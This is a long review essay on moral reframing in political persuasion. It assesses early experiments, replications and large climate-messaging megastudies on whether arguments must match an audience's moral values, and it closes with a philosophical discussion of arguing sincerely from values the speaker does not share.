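| Affordable Care Act, conservatives | Uninsured people mean more disease (purity) | Health care is a right (fairness) | 258 | +0.38 | 0.03 to 0.72 |
| High military spending, liberals | The military helps poor people advance (fairness) | The military unites the nation and keeps it great (loyalty, authority) | 306 | +0.52 | 0.18 to 0.86 |
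| Same-sex marriage, conservatives | Gay couples are patriotic Americans (loyalty) | All citizens deserve equal treatment (fairness) | 261 | +0.58 | 0.18 to 0.98 |
| Same-sex marriage, conservatives | The same loyalty article | A history of skiing | The same 261 | +0.52 | 0.02 to 1.02 |
| English as the official language, liberals | It would help immigrants avoid discrimination (fairness) | A history of neckties | 278 | +0.42 | 0.07 to 0.77 |

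We would see a half-point difference if half the readers moved one step, for instance from "neither" to "agree". That is a lot for an article that takes two minutes to read. But the confidence intervals are wide, and several begin just above zero. The health care article's effect was also smaller, and not quite statistically significant, when the question was about universal health care in general instead of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's 2010 insurance law.

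The experiment on official English came closest to testing values directly, because participants also completed the standard moral questionnaire. The other experiments used political ideology as a stand-in for values. The fairness article raised support by 0.48 points among participants who gave fairness the most weight compared with the other foundations, but had no significant effect among those who gave it the least. This fits the matching hypothesis, the claim that a message persuades more when its values fit those of its audience. But liberals also tend to care more about fairness, and when the researchers entered ideology and fairness into the same analysis, neither clearly explained who was persuaded.

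Irene Bloemraad and colleagues (2016) studied a single issue with a better sample, a representative group of registered voters in California. Feinberg and Willer report in their 2019 review that arguments for giving undocumented immigrants legal status persuaded conservatives only when they appealed to keeping families together. They count family unity as a form of loyalty, but it could equally count as care, since separating parents from children causes obvious suffering and most conservatives also rate care highly. The result therefore shows that the family argument worked, but not which moral foundation made it work.

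### What a comparison of two messages can show

Three of the comparisons in the table set the reframed article against the usual argument for the same policy. That design answers a narrower question than it seems to. Suppose R is the average support among people who read the reframed argument, U the average among those who read the usual argument, and N the average among a control group who read something irrelevant. Then:

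R − U = (R − N) − (U − N)

The first bracket is the effect of the reframed argument, and the second is the effect of the usual argument, which may be negative if it irritates the audience. A study without a control group measures only R − U. If conservatives dislike being lectured about equality, the usual argument could lower their support while the reframed one has no effect, and R − U would still be positive.

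Where a control group exists, we can separate the two effects. On same-sex marriage, conservatives supported the policy 0.58 points more after the loyalty article than after the fairness article, and 0.52 points more than after a control article on the history of skiing. Nearly all of the difference between the loyalty and fairness articles came from the loyalty article raising support. In the 2013 environmental experiment, people who read the purity text scored 0.60 points higher than those who read the care text and 0.39 points higher than those who read the control text about neckties. About a third of the gap between purity and care therefore came from lower scores among people who read the care text. The researchers did not find that the care text had a reliable effect of its own, so that third may be chance. The experiments on health care and military spending had no control group,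 so the two effects can't be separated there.

Comparing two messages still helps an advocate choose what to say, but it is less useful for deciding whether to speak at all. The experiment on official English had the opposite gap, because it included a control group but no other argument for the policy. It shows that the fairness article persuaded liberals, but not that it did so better than an article about national unity would have. An experiment needs both messages and a control group to answer both questions.

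### Candidates for president

The missing control group matters most in two experiments on the 2016 presidential election. In *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, Voelkel and Feinberg tried to turn people against their own side's candidate. In August 2016, 397 participants read one of two attacks on Donald Trump. The attack based on loyalty was that he had put his own interests before the country's and had dodged the draft during the Vietnam War. The attack based on fairness was that he discriminated against Muslims. Among the 85 conservatives, the average stated likelihood of voting for Trump was 75 out of 100 after the fairness attack and 56 after the loyalty attack.

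A gap of 19 points is very large for a message about a famous candidate, but it may not show that the loyalty attack reduced support for Trump. Some conservatives liked Trump's promises to restrict Muslim immigration, and reading a complaint about them could have made those readers more eager to vote for him. Voelkel and Feinberg acknowledge that they cannot tell which message caused the difference, although they think earlier studies with control groups make their own explanation more likely. The two attacks also contained different facts, and a conservative might be troubled to learn about the draft however the message was framed.

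In the companion experiment, 392 people read attacks on Hillary Clinton. The fairness attack was that she had taken millions of dollars from Wall Street banks for speeches, and the loyalty attack was that she had failed the Americans killed in an attack in Benghazi, Libya. Liberals put their likelihood of voting for her at 63 after the fairness attack and 76 after the loyalty attack. But they were equally willing to accept her as president after both.

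The matching hypothesis also requires the gap between the messages' effects to vary by audience, which statisticians call an interaction. Otherwise, one message may simply work better for everyone. The interaction was significant on all three measures in the Trump experiment but on none of them in the Clinton experiment, so the evidence from liberals is much weaker.

Willer's group later ran two much larger experiments, with 4,138 participants in total, reported in *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer, 2023). The researchers invented a Democratic presidential candidate, Scott Miller, who wanted a higher minimum wage, paid parental leave and a programme of public works. In one version of his speech, he defended these policies with "economic justice, fairness, and compassion". In another, he spoke of hard work, tradition and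 loyalty to the country, and called it patriotic to put American families ahead of big donors.

The first experiment used 2,443 people from an online panel. On a scale from 0 to 100, conservatives supported Miller 13 points more when he used the patriotic speech than when he used the one about justice. Their support was also 13 points higher than that of conservatives in a control group, who read about the election system instead of Miller's values. The justice speech made no difference to conservatives' support. The second experiment, with 1,695 people from a nationally representative panel, had no such control group, but conservatives again supported Miller more when he used the patriotic speech, by 10 points. Moderates also preferred the patriotic speech, by 5 points in the first experiment and 4 in the second, which the researchers had not predicted. Liberals as a whole showed no significant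 preference, though the most liberal participants leaned towards the justice speech.

The researchers also varied how far left Miller's policies were. For example, he proposed a minimum wage of $12 in the bolder platform and $9.50 in the moderate one. The bolder platform gained him 4 points in the first experiment and made no significant difference in the second. Miller therefore gained support by changing his moral language but not by moderating his policies, which supports Feinberg and Willer's view that reframing can be an alternative to compromise.

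These are the strongest of the early results, but they probably still overstate what a campaign could achieve. The researchers excluded 917 of the 2,612 people who began the second experiment, including 322 who failed comprehension questions about the text. Ordinary voters pay less attention than the people who remained. When Voelkel and colleagues weighted the results to match the population, the effects were in the same direction but smaller. Miller also had no past that voters might dislike, and no opponent responded to him. When participants in the second experiment had to choose between him and Trump, the patriotic speech helped him overall, but conservatives did not respond to it significantly more than others did.

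### Three explanations of how reframing works

Researchers have proposed three explanations, and more than one may be true.

1. Perceived fit: readers come to see the policy as serving a value they hold.
2. Ease of processing: a message in familiar moral terms is easier to take in, and readers mistake that ease for a sign that the message is right.
3. Group membership: readers infer from the values in a message that its author belongs to their own side, so they trust it.

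Perceived fit has the most evidence behind it. The linking premise in the military spending experiment was that the military reduces inequality. Liberals who read the fairness article agreed with this premise 0.63 points more, on a 5-point scale, than those who read about loyalty and authority. This difference statistically accounted for part of their greater support for military spending. The fairness article's novelty no longer explained the effect once the researchers took agreement with the premise into account. In the marriage experiment, conservatives said the loyalty article resonated with their values more than the fairness article did, and those answers helped explain their support for same-sex marriage. Conservatives likewise thought Scott Miller shared more of their values when he gave the patriotic speech.

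The evidence for ease of processing comes mainly from Kidwell and colleagues. In their third study, people found a recycling appeal easier to process when it matched their politics, and this ease accounted for their stronger intention to recycle. The effect also extended to other green behaviour, such as buying energy-saving bulbs and using less water. A further study ruled out some other differences between the messages as explanations. But a short, clear appeal to any value could be easy to read, so ease of processing alone does not explain why moral values should matter more than clear writing.

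Feinberg and Willer suggested the third explanation in 2013: conservatives might have assumed that a fellow conservative wrote the purity text. Wolsko's team later found evidence for this in their own experiments. The Scott Miller experiments show that a speaker does not have to belong to the audience's party, since participants knew he was a Democrat. But they do not rule out the explanation, because conservatives may have seen him as an unusually independent Democrat. The Collins experiment suggests that a sense of shared identity has limited power to persuade, since the Christian cues barely changed what people planned to do.

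The evidence for all three explanations comes largely from mediation analysis, in which researchers measure a possible cause, such as perceived fit, and check whether it accounts statistically for the message's effect on opinion. The weakness is that researchers assign the messages at random but not the answers about fit, so a reader persuaded for some other reason may still say that the article resonated with his values. Voelkel and colleagues therefore describe their own evidence on this point as correlational. A better test of the third explanation would give the same two arguments to readers who already know the author's politics. If the reframed argument works only by revealing those politics, it should be no more persuasive than the other argument to these readers.

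The arguments in the purity studies may also have worked through emotion. In the 2013 experiment, conservatives felt more disgust after reading the purity text than after reading the care text, which partly accounted for their greater concern about the environment. An argument from patriotism or fairness would have to work differently.

### Early null and inconsistent results

The early results were mixed. Day's team found that messages persuaded opponents in only one of its two studies, and in that study they persuaded only conservatives. Tests of attacks on Clinton gave at best weak evidence of matching. Feinberg and Willer also list two other articles with inconsistent evidence, one by Peterson and Simonovits (2017) and one by van de Rijt and colleagues (2016), who included Feinberg and Willer.

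Their suspicion that weak links caused some of these failures is plausible, and the experiment on military spending shows how to check it, by asking readers whether they accept the linking premise. But if researchers offer this explanation only after a message has failed, they can use it to explain away any result that contradicts the theory. Feinberg and Willer ran pilot tests before their 2015 experiments to confirm that each article expressed the intended value, but those tests could not show whether readers would find the argument convincing.

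The successful studies have other weaknesses. Most used volunteers from Craigslist or online panels, who leaned liberal, so the estimates for conservatives often rested on few people. Nearly all measured opinions immediately after reading, and participants did not hear a reply from the other side. Most also used only one article for each value. If the article about loyalty is more persuasive than the one about fairness, the reason may be the value or the quality of the writing.

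## Replications and large trials: must the message match the audience?

The early experiments mixed up two claims. The general claim is that arguments from purity or patriotism persuade people. The matching hypothesis is that they persuade conservatives more than liberals. If a purity message raises concern about pollution by three points in both groups, the general claim is true and the matching hypothesis is false.

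If a message must match the audience's values to work best, a campaign needs different messages for different audiences and has to know who will receive each one. Otherwise it can look for the best message and send it to everyone.

### Why matching is harder to test

Survey answers vary a great deal from person to person, and this variation can hide a small effect. Suppose that N people take part in an experiment. Half read a message, half read a control text, and all then rate a policy from 0 to 100. If the ratings have a standard deviation of σ (a measure of how widely they spread around the average), the uncertainty in the estimated effect, which statisticians call its standard error, is:

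2σ / √N

To test matching, the researchers estimate the effect among conservatives, estimate it again among liberals, and subtract one from the other. Each estimate now rests on only half the participants, and the subtraction combines the errors of both. With equal numbers on each side, the standard error of the difference is:

4σ / √N

The standard error is twice as large, and because it shrinks only with the square root of N, the researchers need four times as many people to halve it. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 per cent significance level, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The numbers below are for a standard deviation of 25 points, which is typical for such a scale.

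| What the experiment has to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| A message that raises support by 2 points | 4,900 |
| A message that raises support by 2 points more among conservatives than among liberals | 19,600 |
| A message that raises support by 1 point more among conservatives than among liberals | 78,400 |

The last row may be the realistic one. A message that moved conservatives by 2.5 points and liberals by 1.5 would have an average effect of 2 points, but its effects on the two groups would differ by only 1 point.

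Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking for people's opinions both before and after the message. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, the unexplained spread falls from 25 points to 15, and the first two figures fall to about 1,800 and 7,100. Even so, the early experiments, with a few hundred participants each, could reliably detect an effect of matching only if it was very large. The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI warnings on conservatives.

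### The preregistered replications

Small experiments can also exaggerate effects when researchers run many of them and publish mainly the successes. Preregistration partly guards against this, because researchers state their hypotheses and analysis methods before collecting data.

Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, tested separate messages appealing to loyalty, authority and purity. In a pilot study, they asked 96 Americans to match each message to a description of a moral foundation, and about two-thirds chose the intended one. In the main study, 705 Americans each read one of the three messages or a plain request to protect the environment. They then said how likely they were to do things such as composting and carrying reusable bags, and whether they wanted more information.

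Conservatives were less willing than liberals to do these things, and none of the three messages significantly narrowed the gap. But the study does not rule out a modest matching effect. For the purity message, the confidence interval extends to an advantage of about 0.3 points, on a 7-point scale, for a clearly conservative reader over a clearly liberal one. For the loyalty message, it extends to more than half a point. Fewer than a third of the participants were conservatives, or just over 50 for each message.

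Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their control text included a call to protect "the places we live in", which some readers may have taken as an appeal to loyalty. They did not test a message based on care, so their result does not contradict Feinberg and Willer's finding that purity messages did better than care messages among conservatives. Their result does suggest that adding a few words about loyalty or purity to an ordinary environmental appeal achieves little.

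The patriotic appeals tested by Christopher Wolsko and colleagues have done worse in later studies. In *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (2016), they reported that such appeals narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives in attitudes to climate change, intentions to conserve and donations. Kim and colleagues mention an unpublished, preregistered attempt by Jarret Crawford in 2018 that failed to reproduce the key findings of one of the paper's experiments. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer ran two further studies for *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (2026). An appeal to conservative values did not close the divide in attitudes or intentions in either study.

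A third failure concerns a different subject, belief in false news. For *Increasing accuracy motivations using moral reframing does not reduce Republicans' belief in false news* (2023), Stagnaro, Pink and colleagues recruited 2,009 conservative Republicans. Half read an essay called "Truth, an American Value", which quoted the Bible and argued that patriots put honesty above party. The other half read about the history of neckties. All then judged the accuracy of 20 real headlines, some true and some false.

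People who read the essay rated the importance of accuracy about 2 points higher on a 100-point scale, but they were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. The researchers suggest that the change may have been too small to affect anyone's judgment, that readers may have given the answer that seemed expected, or that they may have wanted to be accurate without knowing how to spot a false headline. The sample included no liberals, so the experiment couldn't test whether the message must match the audience. It does show that people can endorse a value when an advocate asks about it and still not act on it.

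Not every replication has failed. *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) reports partly replicating Feinberg and Willer's comparison of purity and care with 699 Turkish speakers. Kim and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Hurst and Stern that tested a broad message drawing on all five foundations and on economic liberty. Conservatives who read it were more supportive of moving away from fossil fuels than those who read a message about care and fairness, but there was little sign that it changed what they intended to do.

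### The ten most-cited climate messages

By 2026 researchers had begun to run megastudies, large experiments that test many messages at once using the same control group and outcome measures. This makes the messages easier to compare, because people who see a purity message answer the same questions in the same month as people who see one about scientific consensus.

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) examines the ten climate messaging strategies that other researchers had cited most. *Nature Climate Change* accepted the study plan in August 2023, before there were results, so the journal could not reject the paper for finding no effect. The researchers first ran five replication studies of three highly cited strategies, with a total of 3,216 participants, and found limited evidence that any of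 the three persuaded people. They then tested all ten on 13,544 Americans.

Six of the ten messages significantly changed more than one of the attitudes the researchers had named in advance, by 1 to 4 percentage points. The effects differed little between the parties, which Voelkel and colleagues consider inconsistent with theories that predict different effects for targeted messages. No message increased donations to environmental causes.

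According to an online summary of *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, the purity message raised concern about climate change the most, by about 2.5 points. A message about preserving the existing system raised people's intentions to act politically the most, by 3.7 points. A message about scientific consensus raised belief in climate change the most, by 3.1 points, but lowered donations by about 4 points.

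These figures favour the general claim. Purity and preservation are values that conservatives stress, and messages based on them were among the most persuasive in the trial. But the trial found little sign that they worked better on Republicans. According to the summary, 12 of 90 tests for a difference between the parties were significant. Chance would produce four or five, so a few of the differences may be real, but they do not amount to a general rule. People already worried about climate change tended to respond more, which is the opposite of what advocates hope reframing will achieve.

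The trial could still have missed a small matching effect. If the participants were spread evenly over ten messages and a control group, each message had about 1,200 readers. By the arithmetic above, and assuming that adjusting for earlier answers cut the spread to 15 points, a comparison of one message with the control could reliably detect a party difference of about 3.4 points. It would often miss a difference of one or two points. But the trial is strong evidence against gaps as large as those in the early experiments, where conservatives responded to a purity message and liberals did not respond at all.

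### The megastudy of climate advocacy

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, focused more on what people do. They invited other researchers to propose messages, received 60 submissions, and tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans. The control group watched a video about tying knots.

Feinberg and Willer are among the study's many co-authors, and the purity message follows their 2013 work. The message described America's "sacred natural monuments" and warned that warming was spoiling the purity of the national parks. Participants then wrote about whether the country's natural world should be kept pure and sacred. The message appealed to love of country as well as to purity, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

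Afterwards, participants could take various actions, which the researchers grouped into three main scores:

- public action, such as signing up for a newsletter or promising to join a march
- political action, such as signing a petition or writing to a representative
- financial action, which combined a donation with a promise to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels.

The message with the most consistent effects was that collective action had worked before and would make people feel good. It was unrelated to conservative values, and it raised public action by 10 percentage points and political action by 6. The purity message came second on both, but the differences were not significant. It had the largest effect on financial action, at 6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 9).

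Among the 6,496 participants who identified as Republicans, most messages had limited effects. The purity message raised their financial action by 7 points (2 to 11), more than any other message. With 17 messages and four outcomes, including the score for personal lifestyle changes, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong perhaps three times in ten. But the effect is probably real, because it agrees with the much better-supported result for the whole sample.

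This is good evidence that a purity message can move Republicans, but not that it moves them more than it moves Democrats. The effect was 7 points among Republicans and 6 points overall. Although the trial was very large, it had only about 360 Republicans for each message, so it could easily have missed a five-point gap between the parties.

The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that the message about collective action also led Republicans to take financial action. That message presented the Sunrise Movement, a group of climate activists, as an example of success. If a message's success depended mainly on matching its audience, praise for climate activists should have been a poor way to reach Republicans.

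A separate patriotic message called conservation a way to protect the American way of life. It was not among the best on the three main scores, but it was the most effective at getting people to write to their representatives. In the control group 41 per cent wrote a letter, and the estimated effect would raise that to about 47 per cent. Similarly, in Voelkel and colleagues' trial, the message about preserving the system did best on political intentions.

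The main doubt about these results is how long they last. Goldwert and colleagues invited everyone back after two weeks and found no difference between any message and the control. Only about a quarter returned, too few to show whether the effects had vanished or shrunk. The groups had also lost different numbers of people during the original survey. The purity result remained after the researchers corrected for this, but the effects of some other messages did not.

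### Why only one trial raised donations

Purity was among the better climate messages in both megastudies, but their results appear to conflict on whether any message can persuade people to give money.

| | Voelkel and colleagues | Goldwert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 13,544 | 31,324 |
| Messages | The 10 most cited | 17, mostly from an open call |
| Main outcomes | Attitudes to climate change | Actions and promises to act |
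| Size of the main effects | 1 to 4 points | Up to 10 points |
| Donations | No message raised them | The purity message raised them by about 70 cents out of $10 |
| Republicans and Democrats | Little difference in effects | Purity worked among Republicans, with no clear sign that it worked better than among Democrats |

Goldwert and colleagues found that the purity message raised donations even when they analysed donations alone. The disagreement therefore doesn't seem to come from their definition of financial action, although half of their score was a promise about banks that cost nothing to make.

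The terms of the gift probably matter more. Goldwert and colleagues asked people to divide $10 between themselves and an environmental organisation, and said they would carry out the choices of 100 participants picked at random. More than 31,000 people took part, so the chance of losing any money was about 1 in 300, and giving the full $10 cost a person about three cents on average. Participants did not know the exact odds, but they knew it was a lottery. The researchers also promised to double the total if at least half the participants gave $5 or more. Giving cost so little that a moving message may have been enough to persuade people to do it.

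This explanation works only if giving cost participants more in the other trial, and accounts of that trial differ. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) describes what participants said they would donate, whereas the online summary says real money was involved. If participants were only stating an intention, giving cost them even less there, and the messages still failed.

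The messages themselves are a better explanation. Goldwert and colleagues asked for proposals that would get people to act, and each message took four or five minutes. Someone who has just written that America's wilderness is sacred may find it awkward to keep the whole $10. Voelkel and colleagues tested messages that researchers had cited as changing opinions, and a person can change an opinion without wanting to donate. According to the summary, the messages that changed attitudes most did no better on donations, and sometimes did worse.

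Luck may also have contributed to the result, because the best of 17 messages will usually look somewhat more effective than it is. The analysis of donations alone was exploratory, and the evidence that purity raises donations comes from one trial with stakes of a few cents. Willer and his colleagues plan to test the most effective messages in field experiments, outside a survey.

### What conservatives put first

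Both megastudies sorted people by party. But the theory behind matching is about a person's own values, and party is a poor guide to those. A Republican may care little about purity, so a test that assumes all Republicans value it could miss a real effect.

In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by finding out what each participant valued most. They ran three experiments, two of them preregistered, with 3,455 people in samples that matched the census and were balanced by party. Most liberals and most conservatives put care and compassion first. A climate message that appealed to a person's own top value modestly increased outcomes such as concern and support for climate policies across the political spectrum. When the message appealed to a value wrongly presumed to be the person's top value, it backfired among moderates and conservatives.

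This is the best recent evidence for matching, but it undermines the usual advice. An advocate who follows the stereotype and sends every conservative a message about purity will misjudge what most of them value most. Matching may not explain all of the benefit, either. Care was the most common top value, so the matched message was often about care, and such messages may work well whether or not they match the reader's top value.

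*Green and Good?* describes a preregistered experiment in which 715 American adults read climate messages based on five moral frames. Messages that fitted a person's own moral foundations did not increase support for climate policy. People did not think these messages were more effective, but they did think a message was less effective when it failed to fit. Together with the backfire that Reinero and colleagues found, this suggests that knowing an audience may be useful mainly for avoiding a bad message.

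The backfire is hard to reconcile with the megastudies. If most conservatives put care first, a purity message doesn't match most of them, yet Goldwert and colleagues found that one worked well with Republicans. Their text may have worked because it combined purity with patriotism and affection for familiar places, all of which can appeal to a reader who puts care first. People can also respond to a value they hold but don't rank highest, and a message may backfire only when people feel they are being told who they are. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other.

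### Objections to the theory behind matching

Reinero and colleagues' finding should not have been a surprise, because conservatives had already rated care highest in the survey by Graham, Nosek and Haidt. According to moral foundations theory, conservatives endorse purity more than liberals do. Advocates of matching have often inferred that conservatives also endorse purity more than care, but this isn't part of the theory and doesn't follow from it.

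An argument must appeal to a value that the listener ranks above the values on the other side, as in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's account of defeat. Comparing groups cannot show how a listener ranks values. If conservatives give all five foundations similar weight, the theory gives no reason to expect purity to persuade them better than care. It predicts only that purity will be a poor choice for liberals, but purity does not seem to have been a poor choice for them in the megastudy of the most-cited messages.

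A defender could reply that conservatives have already heard the argument from care many times and rejected it, while the argument from purity is new to them. That is plausible, and it fits Feinberg and Willer's observation that environmentalists rarely mention purity. But if it is right, the purity message works because it is new, so its effect should fade as it becomes familiar, and a new argument from care might work just as well.

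Another objection concerns what the questionnaire measures. Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, argue that the gap between liberals and conservatives depends on which group a question is about. This matters for persuasion. A conservative who believes in respect for authority, for example, may be thinking of parents, pastors and police officers. An environmental message that asks him to follow the advice of authorities may make him think of the federal government or a panel of climate scientists, and he may feel no duty to defer to either. He would then hold the value in general but not apply it in the case the advocate needs. Blumenau and Lauderdale's comparison of concrete wrongs, in which left and right largely agreed, raises a similar doubt.

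Other theories may also explain why a message works. *Framing Climate Change Impacts as Moral Violations* reports that liberals found messages about care and fairness more credible and that this helped to persuade them, but credibility mattered less for conservatives. A message may therefore seem to match its audience when readers simply find it believable. Voelkel and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. Their most successful messages changed several possible causes of persuasion at once, so they could not tell which were responsible.

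Despite these results, moral foundations theory may still be right as a description of moral judgment. People judge some acts as disloyal or disgusting as well as harmful, and conservatives give these reasons more often than liberals do. But the theory is a much weaker guide to which argument will change a particular person's mind.

### The verdict on matching

The general claim has held up. Messages appealing to purity and patriotism did well in two megastudies with almost 45,000 participants in total, even compared with other messages that experts had reason to think would work. The effects on opinion are a few points at most, and nobody has shown that they last.

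Matching messages to the audience's party has held up less well. The usual version says that conservatives need appeals to purity or loyalty and liberals need appeals to care or fairness, which predicts a clear difference between the parties. Voelkel and colleagues found little of that difference, and most of the smaller replications did not find it either. A difference of a point or two is still possible, but it would rarely justify the expense of writing separate messages and working out who should get which.

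The strongest evidence that matching matters comes from the two experiments with Scott Miller, the invented Democratic candidate. His patriotic speech did better than his justice speech with conservatives but not with liberals as a whole, and the samples were large enough to take seriously. But participants were judging a person, and voters may reasonably treat a politician's values as a guide to what he will do in office. They have less reason to care about the values of whoever wrote a paragraph on carbon emissions. Matching may therefore matter more for choosing a candidate than for judging a policy.

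Matching the message to the audience may also matter more on some issues than on others. Both megastudies were about climate change, on which most Americans have heard the arguments and know where their party stands. No comparable trial has tested the early results on marriage, prisons or health care.

Whether it helps to match a message to the individual is still an open question. Reinero and colleagues found a modest benefit, and *Green and Good?* found none. Both found a disadvantage to mismatching, and advocates who rely on a stereotype of the other side are the most likely to mismatch. A campaign that cannot ask its listeners what they value would do better to start with a message about care, a value most conservatives share, and to test a patriotic or purity message against it before assuming that conservatives need one.

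## Arguing sincerely from values one does not share

An advocate who tests a patriotic message may not be especially patriotic herself. Even if the message works, it may be dishonest for her to send it, and she may not want to.

Suppose a speaker asks a Baptist congregation to support college classes in prisons. She argues that Christians believe anyone can be redeemed, that classes help prisoners change, and that Christians therefore have a reason to support the classes. Three kinds of speaker could give this speech.

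- The believer is a Christian and supports the classes partly for this reason. Andrew Sullivan was a believer in this sense when he praised marriage to conservatives.
- The open outsider is an atheist and says so. She tells the congregation that she does not share their faith but thinks it supports the classes.
- The pretender is an atheist who begins, "As a Christian".

Many speakers fall in between. Some hold the value weakly, and others never mention what they believe.

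### Reasoning from conjecture

The philosopher John Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, set out a rule for arguing from values one does not share. His wider subject was public reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes as the requirement that the rules of common life be justifiable to everyone they are meant to bind. Some citizens may believe that their religion forbids them to accept a political order based on such rules. Rawls allowed others to reason with them "from conjecture", which means starting from what one takes to be the listener's own doctrine and trying to show that it can support a reasonable political view. He required speakers to be open about what they are doing and to say that they do not assert the premises they argue from.

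Rawls wanted only to show believers that they could endorse a fair constitutional order, whereas an advocate usually wants support for a particular bill. But his condition suits reframed arguments well, because an advocate can believe both premises without sharing the audience's values. The value premise describes the audience, and an atheist can truthfully say that Baptists believe in redemption. The linking premise is a claim about prisoners, which she can also believe. She would say something false only if she claimed or implied that redemption was her own reason for supporting the classes.

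The legal scholar Schwartzman developed Rawls's idea in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012) and replied to the objections that such reasoning is insincere, that it is a kind of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret other people's beliefs. Rawls's condition largely answers the objection about sincerity. The charge of imperialism is more serious when the speaker has power over the listeners, as when an official tells a religious minority what its scripture really requires, than when the listeners are a congregation that can vote the other way.

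The objection about authority causes the most trouble in practice. An outsider may know that Baptists believe in redemption without knowing how they rank it against justice for victims, and the argument's third step depends on that ranking. Even insiders get this wrong. Other Christian leaders rejected the pro-life case against mercury made by Mitchell Hescox, an evangelical minister. An outsider should therefore present her conclusion as open to correction by her listeners.

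### Which speakers are manipulating their audience

An advocate who pretends to share her listeners' Christian faith lies about herself, and they may rely on the lie. Few of them will read the research on prison classes, so they may trust a fellow Christian to have reported it fairly. They would have good reason to feel used if they found out, even if the classes worked.

It is less obvious that the open outsider does nothing wrong, because people often assume that a sincere speaker argues only from what she believes. In *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge*, Hinchman proposes a different standard for assertions meant to inform. A speaker should help her audience believe what she thinks they are warranted in believing in their context, which may differ from her own. The open outsider meets this standard if she thinks that the congregation's faith, together with the evidence about prisons,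 supports the classes. She is not being honest if she privately thinks the classes achieve nothing, even though she admits her atheism.

A speaker who keeps quiet about her own beliefs is a harder case. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey 2023) describes someone who argues for a conclusion she considers true and justified but deliberately leaves out accurate information because she fears it would lead the listener to the wrong conclusion. An atheist who hides her atheism for this reason fits the description. How much the omission matters depends on whether she asks her listeners to trust her. Her atheism is irrelevant in a leaflet that cites its evidence, but if she asks a congregation to take her word for the evidence, they may reasonably want to know who she is.

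People who hold the values they appeal to can manipulate others in the same way. A fiscal conservative who sincerely hates waste is still being dishonest if he quotes the average cost of a prisoner and leaves out that releasing one saves the state far less.

Chrisman's *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate* distinguishes expressive sincerity, roughly saying what one thinks, from discursive integrity, roughly standing by the commitments one takes on in speaking. Both matter when an advocate appeals to her audience's values. If she tells conservatives that patriotism supports her climate bill, she should be ready to discuss whether the bill would weaken American industry against foreign rivals. If she stops discussing patriotism as soon as it counts against her, she was only using it to win them over, whether or not she loves her country.

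Philosophers also disagree about whether trying to change someone's politics is respectful at all. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats offering people reasons on moral matters as an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, argues that people keep their political beliefs largely for personal reasons unrelated to evidence, and that a persuader who ignores those reasons is insensitive. Marshall's objection applies to ordinary arguments at least as much as to reframed ones, because someone who reframes an argument has tried to find out what the listener cares about.

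### Why people seldom reframe

Before testing reframed articles in their 2015 paper, Feinberg and Willer checked whether people reframe arguments without being told to. They asked 93 liberals who supported same-sex marriage to write four or five sentences that would persuade conservatives who opposed it. They also asked 84 conservatives to persuade liberals that English should be the official language. Writers could win $50 if their arguments later worked. Research assistants then judged which values each argument used, and an argument could count in more than one row of the table.

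| What the argument did | Liberals writing for conservatives | Conservatives writing for liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Used values typical of the audience | 9% | 8% |
| Used values typical of the writer's own side | 74% | 70% |
| Contradicted the audience's values | 34% | 14% |

A third of the liberals therefore wrote something likely to annoy the conservatives they were trying to persuade. One told them that their religion should have no part in American law. The 9 per cent figure is a little harsh because the researchers counted care, which most conservatives share, as a liberal value, so some of the arguments in the second row may have suited their readers well.

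The writers may not have thought of using the other side's values, or they may have thought of it and refused. To find out, Feinberg and Willer showed new participants a reframed article and an ordinary one and asked which would persuade the other side better. Of the 171 liberals, 64 per cent chose the reframed article, as did 85 per cent of the 105 conservatives. Among those who chose it, 20 per cent of the liberals and 6 per cent of the conservatives said they would not use it. Most participants could therefore recognise that a reframed argument would be more persuasive, even though they would probably not have written one, and only a minority objected to using one.

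Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, studied why some people object to arguing this way. They asked 249 American liberals who cared about the environment to imagine running a workshop for local conservatives and to choose an opening message. One message used the language of care, and the other used the conservative language of loyalty, authority and purity. Seventy-three per cent chose the conservative message. They tended to say it would work better, while those who rejected it tended to say they wanted to be true to their own beliefs.

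The participants also rated how comfortable, content and sincere they would feel using each message, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Using the conservative message | Using the liberal message |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose the conservative message | 3.09 | 3.27 |
| People who chose the liberal message | 3.17 | 3.75 |

Both groups felt better about the liberal message, but the difference was very small among those who chose the conservative one. Hardly anyone expected to feel dishonest or disgusted with themselves over either message.

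The participants' written comments show that different kinds of speaker made the same choice. One who chose the conservative message believed in its values, explaining that not being conservative "doesn't mean that I don't believe those things either". Another thought it was the only message with any hope, because conservatives probably "applaud the suffering of those they disagree with". Someone with that view of an audience could hardly follow Rawls's rule and explain openly why they chose the message.

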